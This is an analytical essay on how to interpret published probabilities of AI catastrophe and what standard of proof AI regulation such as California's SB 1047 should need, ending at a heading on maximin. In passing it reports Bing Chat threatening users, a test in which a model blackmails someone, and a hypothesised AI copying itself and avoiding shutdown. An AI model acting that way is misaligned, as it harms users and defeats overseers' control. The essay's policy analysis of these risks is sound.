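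Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are degrees of belief. Someone with a 10% degree of belief in a catastrophe thinks it is as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Two people can have the same evidence and different degrees of belief without either making an arithmetic mistake. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. An engineer who has seen one prototype in ten fail would give the same number, but based on far more evidence.

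Even specialists can misreport what an estimate measures. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this figure as the probability of that scenario, and the institute corrected the report after critics objected.

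### The main estimates

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) took place in 2022. According to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections) and 89 experts took part over four months. Participants made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in Normal Tech.

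The largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", up from 5% a year earlier, and that the mean was 18%. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* The question had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so its 10% is not directly comparable with the tournament's 3%.

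Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations got a reply. Across three versions of the question, 51% of those who answered put the chance at 10% or more. If all the non-respondents would have given a lower figure, the share among all invited researchers would be about 5%, and if they would all have given at least 10%, it would be about 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who decline may well differ from those who answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read an earlier version of the survey and refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. On the other side, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because they publish less than they used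 to.

A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar question beforehand. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The wording of AI Impacts' questions made little difference to researchers' answers about extinction but a large difference to their answers about timing. In 2023, three of the four versions of the extinction question had a median answer of 5% and the other had 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. Because the two dates are 56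 years apart, the timing answers are poor evidence of a considered view.

In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest at the risks AI companies were taking, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his own estimate of the chance that AI would kill all humans. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Spread evenly over the decade, 10% is about 1% a year, roughly 27 times the rate implied by the median AI expert's forecast in the tournament. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", according to MyJoyOnline, so his estimate concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

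Other prominent people have given similar or higher estimates. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean much less than extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of about 50% in an interview series whose makers admit that their sample is unrepresentative. These statements show that some well-informed people are very worried, but they cannot show how common that worry is.

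Experts and superforecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. LEAP also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave it a 2% chance if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

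Estimates of smaller disasters can still conflict. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and they gave 18 of those risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. LEAP's answers imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event with a far lower death threshold. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the risks overlap and the MIT definition covers harms that LEAP's does not. People also tend to give higher totals when a question lists the possibilities one by one.

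### A debate between worried and sceptical forecasters

Few people changed their minds during the 2022 tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people for a longer debate between a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

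The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent testers that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

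The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon and how completely AI might do harm, and less about whether it could. A government that waits for such groups to agree on this century's risk may wait a long time, since the evidence they expected by 2030 would barely narrow the gap between their estimates.

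### Reference classes

Forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one in question, and adjust from there. To estimate how likely a couple is to divorce, for example, they might start with the divorce rate among similar couples. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used this method to estimate the probability that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the reference classes and how they were combined.

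The highest estimates came from treating AI as a newly capable species. By one measure, 67% of large animals died out soon after humans reached their habitats. Comparing AI to other proposed threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovas, gave an average of only about 0.005%. Other comparisons included product defects and harmful incidents with existing AI systems.

One more class was inventions that had once seemed threatening. None has caused extinction, so the estimate depends entirely on a starting assumption and on the number of inventions. With the standard assumption that Freitas-Groff used, the formula after *n* harmless inventions is

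estimated chance for the next one = 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Counting seven threatening inventions gives about 6%, and counting 80 gives about 0.6%. The estimate therefore depends on judgments such as whether the telegraph belongs on the list. The method of averaging matters just as much. For the species class, an ordinary weighted average was 6.7%, while a geometric average, which gives less influence to the highest figures, was 0.5%.

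Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and full of subjective judgements, but argues that it gives a non-speculative reason for concern and that most of the reference classes do not support a probability of doom above 50%. The second conclusion is more secure because it holds for nearly every class. The exercise also helps locate disagreements. If one person starts from 6% and another from 0.005%, they may be disagreeing about whether AI is more like a new species or an asteroid.

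### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these estimates are too unreliable for governments to use. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and all of them fail for extinction caused by AI.

Inductive estimates rely on past cases, and no past case is similar enough to an AI catastrophe. We can infer little from the extinction of mammoths about whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deductive estimates rely on a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid that nobody has seen, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. We have no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

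That leaves subjective estimates, which the public can accept only by trusting a forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

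They argue that a good track record does not solve the problem, because it mostly reflects ordinary events. They imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answered separate sets of questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to identify the better forecaster using a common type of score.

The error in this example is easier to detect than it looks. Suppose the second forecaster assigned a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability was one in a million. Almost certainly none would happen, and by the rule of three, 300 cases without an event are enough to reject the 1% estimate. Researchers could run such a test with rare political or financial events. But the point about past cases would still stand, since a person who judges rare political events well may still judge AI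 badly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that a government's restrictions are legitimate only if it explains them to the people affected. In their view, a forecaster's 10% estimate of the risk does not provide that explanation, even if the forecaster is right. The argument is strongest against measures such as a ban on open models, which would impose losses on people who could reasonably reject the estimate.

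Some critics go further and say that the claims cannot be tested. The newsletter Big Technology called the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" and said that a percentage only makes guesswork seem mathematical. In GZERO Media, the political scientist Ian Bremmer objected that the argument for extinction is vague. When challenged to say how AI would end humanity, Hubinger's former colleague Jacob Coxon mentioned a new virus or attacks on critical infrastructure, which Bremmer regards as crises and not the end of civilisation.

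The objection is right about the headline number, because humanity's survival until 2036 would be only weak evidence against it. Hubinger could say that he gave survival a chance of up to 90%, and survival is only about 1.1 times as likely on a sceptic's view as on a 10% estimate of extinction risk. Nobody could observe the other outcome either. But his reasons can be tested sooner. He worries that AI may soon become able to improve itself, and if it has not become able to by 2036, his argument would be much weaker.

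### What refusing a number implies

Defenders of probability estimates reply that governments cannot avoid them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that every decision involves an implicit forecast. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year and cut the chance of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the yearly chance of the loss without the rule is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because the risk is too small is treating that chance as lower than 0.1%, whether or not it states a figure.

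A government's decision not to impose a rule implies at most an upper limit on the probability it assigns to catastrophe. Sometimes it does not imply even that, because the government may doubt that the rule would work, or think it illegitimate to impose one on such weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the arithmetic behind the limit and still object to a minister who presents a 10% probability of catastrophe as a finding.

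*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who forecasts AI progress well. An official who says only that a risk is "serious" can never be shown wrong. People also use the same word for very different probabilities. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's estimate should be about a thousand times lower.

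Policymakers can still make some choices when estimates vary widely. If a measure is worthwhile whenever the chance of extinction this century is above 0.1%, the tournament's median superforecaster, at 0.38%, and median AI expert, at 3%, should both support it. If the threshold is 1%, only the expert should. One reader of Hanania's article similarly argued that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, so their dispute with the forecasters is partly about which policies meet those criteria. Some decision rules also don't require precise probabilities.

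Another problem with both low and high estimates is that they usually reflect what forecasters expect governments to do about the risk. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their optimism is not a reason to avoid regulation. To judge a rule, a government needs an estimate of the chance of catastrophe without it, which most surveys do not collect.

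### Track records on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if any of these estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in other fields. But Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

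Some of the misses were large. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

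Some forecasts have been accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%, but the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low.

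The forecasting errors are also related, because if AI improves faster than expected, it will probably beat forecasts in mathematics, programming and revenue together. A long list of errors may therefore amount to one large mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts take this view and expect the errors to even out. Others think the superforecasters' usual method of starting from past rates of change works badly for AI.

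None of this tests anyone's ability to predict a disaster. People who forecast progress can follow a trend and learn from their mistakes within months. A 2015 study found that superforecasters were as accurate about events 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The tournament, however, asked about events up to 78 years away.

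The chance of a disaster also depends on how well people control AI and respond to its failures, not only on how capable it becomes. Suppose progress could only be slow or rapid, and someone accepted the LEAP experts' estimates that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity has a 2% chance if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. If Todd's results persuaded this person to raise the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80%, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 3.6% to 8.4%. Superforecasters who gave low figures because they expected slow progress should raise them for the same reason. But the 2% and the 10% are guesses about human control and response, and a good record of forecasting benchmark results does not show who guesses well about those.

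Forecasts of harm would be a more relevant test. LEAP's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, or $31 billion if it is rapid. Repeatedly predicting such losses well would show some skill at judging the damage that follows from new AI abilities, though only for a kind of damage that happens every year.

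## How much proof a rule should need

Forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century range from 0.12% to 20%, so governments have to decide what to do with inconclusive evidence. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to justify a given measure. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence stays inconclusive.

### Courts, medicines and chemicals

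A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but someone suing for damages usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The standards differ because the mistakes differ. Let *A* be the harm from acting on a false claim, *W* the harm from failing to act on a true one, and *q* the probability that the claim is true. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *A*, and not acting has an expected loss of *q* × *W*. Acting is therefore better on average when

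*q* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *W*)

In a civil case, wrongly awarding $10,000 is about as bad as wrongly refusing it, so a court should award the money if the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. For criminal cases, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the harm of convicting an innocent person (*A*) is ten times the harm of acquitting a guilty one (*W*), a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

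Who has the burden of proof can matter as much as how much proof is required. Suppose tests leave a 10% chance that a new drug damages the heart. Most countries require a manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, so this one would probably stay off the market. If the regulator instead had to show that the drug was probably harmful, the company could sell it despite the same test results.

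American law long placed the burden of proof on the regulator for most industrial chemicals. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. Two years later a federal court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Since 2007 the European Union has required companies to supply safety data before they sell a chemical in more than small quantities. American pesticide rules fall between these two approaches. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues describes how regulators study a pesticide's toxicity but can also grant conditional approvals and emergency exemptions.

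AI developers could not meet the standard of proof used for medicines, because no feasible trial can rule out a small risk of catastrophe. If developers had to prove safety to that standard, they could not release any capable model, but requiring governments to prove danger would prevent them from restricting any model until a disaster had happened.

### What SB 1047 required

California's legislators faced this choice in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary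 person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it already took marginal risk into account.

Most of its duties concerned how developers worked. They had to publish a safety protocol, record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they could not punish whistleblowers. Other provisions went further, requiring developers to be able to shut a model down promptly and barring them from releasing one that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. If a violation hurt someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

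Legislators changed both the standard and the burden of proof while drafting the bill. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version let a developer make a "positive safety determination" only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, so doubt counted against the developer. The final version required "reasonable care", and the state's attorney general would have had to convince a court that a developer had not taken it. The court could have considered whether the developer's safety protocol was worse than those for comparable models. A developer as careful as its competitors might therefore have met the standard even if nobody knew whether its model was dangerous.

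### The objections and the veto

Opponents said there was too little evidence to justify such a law. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. She cited the 2024 paper on open models by Kapoor and colleagues, who had found most earlier studies of misuse incomplete. Their finding is a good reason to say that nobody had shown the danger to be large, but it does not show that it was small.

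Industry groups made a stronger claim in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of that kind. If lawmakers must wait for it, they cannot pass a rule in time to prevent the first catastrophe.

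In a letter to the speaker of the California State Assembly on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) said there was no evidentiary basis for "such a restrictive law", but they welcomed its public reporting requirements and supported its whistleblower protections. They doubted that restricting open models would work, because Californians could download a model released in another state. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons.

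Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", but also that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His main complaint was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security, while large models would face strict rules even for basic tasks.

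Lofgren mainly doubted that the danger was large, while Newsom mainly doubted that the bill would reduce it at a reasonable cost, so they wanted evidence of different things. Better evidence of the danger would not have resolved Newsom's objection, and might have strengthened it if it concerned small models. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), Wiener replied that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

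### The case for strong evidence

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers had set out a general position on AI policy and evidence. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, named SB 1047 as a sign of disagreement about the evidence, without saying whether Newsom should sign it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If legislators do not understand a risk, a major law against it may do more harm than good.
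2. Researchers have only a limited understanding of AI's risks and of how to reduce them.
3. "Highly committal" policy should therefore require evidence of risk that meets a high standard.
4. In the meantime, governments and researchers should produce better evidence and agree on how to respond to it.

The 17 researchers expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future and wanted ways to detect danger early. They also objected that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in American and European policy.

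The first two premises are plausible, but the third does not follow from them alone, because inaction on a poorly understood risk can also do more harm than good. The argument also needs the premise that a mistaken law is usually worse, or harder to undo, than a mistaken delay. That is often true, because companies organise themselves around a law and then resist its repeal. But some delays are also hard to undo. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no later law can recall every copy.

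The position was also vague about how much evidence would be enough. Casper and colleagues wrote that the position's four milestones for research and policy were easy to agree with but unworkable as goals, because nobody could tell when policymakers had reached them. The first milestone, for example, was a classification of AI risks, and a detailed one already existed. Without a clear test for reaching each milestone, policymakers could wait indefinitely.

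The 17 researchers have since made more specific proposals and moved much closer to their critics. In July 2025 they and three others urged governments to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and to protect outsiders who test models in good faith. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to hold back regulation.

### Process rules and substantive rules

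Casper and colleagues reply that policymakers cannot simply rely on the existing evidence, because it is skewed. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so other researchers could not learn from them. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. Checking whether a model insults a social group, for example, is much easier than finding subtle bias in the words it associates with that group.

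Researchers may also overlook harm. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of 100 prominent AI papers in which only 2% mentioned any potential negative effects of the technology. It also reports that 88% of AI faculty at a handful of prestigious universities had worked for large technology companies or received funding from them.

The skew can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. A test in which a model blackmails someone attracts far more attention than one in which it behaves well, and Summerfield and colleagues found that research on AI misbehaviour relied too heavily on striking anecdotes. The skew is a reason to trust the published evidence less, but it does not show that AI is more dangerous than the evidence suggests.

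Casper and colleagues distinguish two types of rule. A process rule concerns how developers work, such as a duty to document, test or report. A substantive rule limits what they may build, release or use. In food regulation, a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule and a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of scientific knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these can produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules that would help.

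They expect critics to object that the paperwork would burden developers, and reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of it. They also expect critics to object that process rules would lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

Their argument is strongest for rules that make companies disclose what they already know. It is weaker when a process rule has the effect of a substantive one. Requiring a successful clinical trial before a drug can be sold, for example, regulates a process but also limits what a company may sell. Similarly, requiring a model to pass an outside audit before release could keep it off the market. The reply about stricter rules also assumes that policymakers will interpret the information well and won't, for example,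 penalise the companies that test most because they report the most failures.

Disclosure rules also have to overcome companies' incentive not to document dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against doing so because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company required to disclose its tests but not to run any could avoid this legal risk by testing less.

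SB 1047 contained both process and substantive rules, and the strongest objections concerned the substantive ones, which helps explain why the fight over the bill was partly unnecessary. Lofgren and Eshoo supported several of its process rules, and the 17 researchers wanted more transparency. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relied mainly on process rules.

### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

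Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have long demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation. The California report details how the tobacco industry did this. By the mid-1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they publicly emphasised uncertainty and supported organisations that called for more studies. The first American warning on cigarette packs came in 1966 and said only that smoking "may be hazardous".

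Oil companies behaved similarly. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil researchers later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

The tobacco comparison is imperfect because smoking was already killing people when the companies denied it, and researchers could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody can make that comparison for an AI catastrophe that has not happened. Also, unlike the tobacco companies, several AI companies warn about the danger themselves while continuing to sell their products. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a statement about the risk of extinction, according to Roll Call.

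Fossil fuels are a closer comparison than tobacco, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected much of it. But they relied on well-established physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. Both comparisons work better for harm that AI may already be doing, such as contributing to suicides, where companies hold many of the relevant records. Even then, a company that denies causing harm might be right. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not claiming that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies.

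Casper and colleagues print three calls for more evidence with the subjects removed, and readers have to guess which came from the debate on AI and which from the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. The calls are hard to tell apart, but that is weak evidence of bad faith, because an honest sceptic would ask for more evidence in much the same words as a dishonest one. The difference between the tobacco companies' private research and their public statements showed their dishonesty. A duty to disclose internal safety tests would help outsiders find any similar difference at AI companies.

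Demands for more evidence are sometimes right, and the two industries are famous partly because theirs were wrong. In 1977 American regulators proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress suspended the ban, ordered more research and required a warning label. Scientists later found that the process that caused cancer in rats does not occur in people, and the label requirement ended in 2000. Congress had postponed a substantive rule and adopted process rules, much as Casper and colleagues recommend for AI.

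S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, said that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Whether that is true depends on who has to provide the proof. The demand delayed action on cigarettes because governments had to show that smoking was harmful. If tobacco companies had been required to show that smoking was safe, the same demand would have taken cigarettes off the market.

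### Who gains from the argument

Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 researchers whose paper called for a high standard of evidence had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of World Labs and Databricks, but the paper listed only their academic affiliations. When the group restated its case in July 2025, it disclosed members' company roles.

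These ties do not show that the argument is wrong. The other 12 researchers made the same argument, and the paper also supported transparency requirements that companies might dislike. But readers who did not know about the ties could not take them into account, which is a serious fault in a paper about how policymakers should use evidence.

People who warn about AI can have interests too. Hiscott describes the cynical view that AI companies issue warnings to make regulators depend on them for advice, which would give the industry more control over its own oversight. Lofgren and Eshoo similarly worried that if only a few large companies had to comply with SB 1047, those companies could influence regulators to protect their own power. Warnings can also advertise a company's models, because calling a model dangerous suggests that it is capable.

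Google and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047, a bill they might have been expected to welcome if their warnings about AI were only a way to obtain favourable rules. Their opposition counts against the simplest version of that cynical explanation, although a company can want regulation in general and still oppose a particular bill. It also shows that a company's warnings are a poor guide to which rules it will accept.

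A statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. A company gives up little by saying that AI in general may be dangerous, but it loses sales if it reports that its own model failed a safety test and delays the release, so that report deserves more weight. Similarly, an investor in AI companies who supports a strict rule is more persuasive than one who opposes it.

### Stronger proof for costlier measures

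Most people in this dispute could accept a sliding standard, under which a measure needs stronger evidence the more it costs and the harder it is to reverse. The formula for courts shows why. Suppose a reporting duty would waste $10 million if the danger is not real and prevent a net loss of $1 billion if it is. The duty is worth having if the probability of danger is above about 1%. If a ban would waste $10 billion in the first case and prevent a net loss of $20 billion in the second, the threshold is 33%.

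Reversibility matters because it limits the harm a mistake can do. An unnecessary ban does less damage if it expires after two years unless legislators renew it. Likewise, if a government can still act once the evidence improves, the only harm from waiting is what occurs in the meantime.

The sliding standard's weak point is that nobody knows how much waiting would cost. If clear warnings will come in time, postponing the ban might cost only $1 billion even if the danger is real, and the threshold rises to 91%. If the first clear sign is a disaster, waiting might cost $1 trillion, and the threshold falls to 1%. Two people could therefore agree on the standard, the evidence and the cost of the ban, and still disagree about whether to impose it. A warning also helps only if there is time to act on it. Transformer cautioned that if legislators began work only after a model had shown a dangerous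 capability, a law might take another 24 months and come too late.

The year after the veto revealed little about how risky it is to wait. By June 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues, evidence had grown that AI models could help novices make weapons. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Legislators had better evidence after the delay, and no known AI catastrophe happened during it, but a single year without one is weak evidence that waiting was safe.

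The British government's Stern Review put the cost of inaction on climate change at 5% to 20% of world economic output a year, compared with about 1% for cutting emissions. Critics objected that these figures depended on how much weight the review gave to the distant future. At an interest rate of 1.4% a year, close to the one the review used, avoiding a $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth about $249 billion today. At 5.5%, it is worth less than $5 billion. For AI, people also disagree about what the loss would be and whether it would happen at all.

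This uncertainty matters less for cheap measures. Even if going without the $10 million reporting duty would leave society only $100 million worse off when the danger is real, the duty is worth having if the probability of that danger is above about 9%. But it can prevent those losses only if someone reads the reports and acts on them.

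## Choosing when the probabilities are unreliable

A sliding standard of proof still requires a probability to compare with its threshold, but forecasters' estimates for an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of more than 100. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have proposed several rules for making decisions under deep uncertainty, but these rules can lead to different choices even in a simple case.

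Suppose that a measure against an AI disaster costs $1 billion, the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and the measure has a 30% chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen. Suppose also that forecasters' estimates of the chance of the disaster, over the period the measure covers, range from 0.01% to 5%. Some real estimates are higher, including most of those in the MIT survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

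### Expected value

The earlier test of whether a rule is worth its cost was an application of the expected-value rule, which chooses the option with the best outcome on average. With *p* again as the probability of the disaster without the measure, the test here is

*p* × 0.3 × 1,000 > 1

so *p* has to be above about 0.33%. At 0.01% the measure saves only 0.03 on average, and at 5% it saves 15. The forecasters' estimates therefore give opposite answers.

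The threshold also depends on how well the measure works, which is usually in doubt. If the measure prevents only 10% of disasters, the threshold rises to 1%. If it prevents 2%, the threshold is 5%, and even the most worried forecaster would expect the measure to break even at best.

Some measures might make a disaster more likely. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI might do so. If many services rely on the same model, one flaw in it could expose them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a measure is equally likely to cut the risk by 30% or raise it by 10%, its average effect is a 10% cut, and the threshold probability of disaster that would justify it is 1%. If it is equally likely to cut or raise the risk by 30%, its average effect is zero, and no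 probability of disaster would justify it.

An average can also mislead if the measure works worst where the danger is greatest. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to turn out weaker, with a 0.1% chance of disaster, or stronger, with a 5% chance. The measure prevents 60% of disasters involving the weaker systems, but the stronger ones always get around it. Multiplying its average effectiveness (30%) by the average probability (2.55%) and by 1,000 suggests a saving of 7.65. The true saving is only 0.3 (0.5 × 0.1% × 60% × 1,000), so the measure is not worth its cost.

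A government that cannot choose between two estimates might take a weighted average, which the higher estimate tends to dominate. In the original example, the average passes 0.33% once the 5% estimate has a weight of about 6.5%, so a government that was 93% confident in the 0.01% estimate should still adopt the measure. This is reasonable in itself, since people prepare for many things they do not expect to happen.

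The main objection to expected value is that tiny chances of vast losses can determine the result. Some people count extinction as a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all future lives. If the loss is a billion instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 300 million. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is above or below that, so the decision depends almost entirely on how large a loss someone has imagined. If the loss is infinite, every option that leaves some chance of extinction has an infinite expected loss, and the rule gives no reason to prefer a measure that nearly eliminates the danger over one that does nothing.

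Ignoring very small probabilities would avoid this, but the answer would then depend on how people divide up the danger. If there were 100 routes to disaster, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, a government that ignored chances below 1 in 10,000 would ignore every route. Together they would make a disaster about 0.5% likely, which is enough to justify the measure.

### Maximin and the precautionary principle

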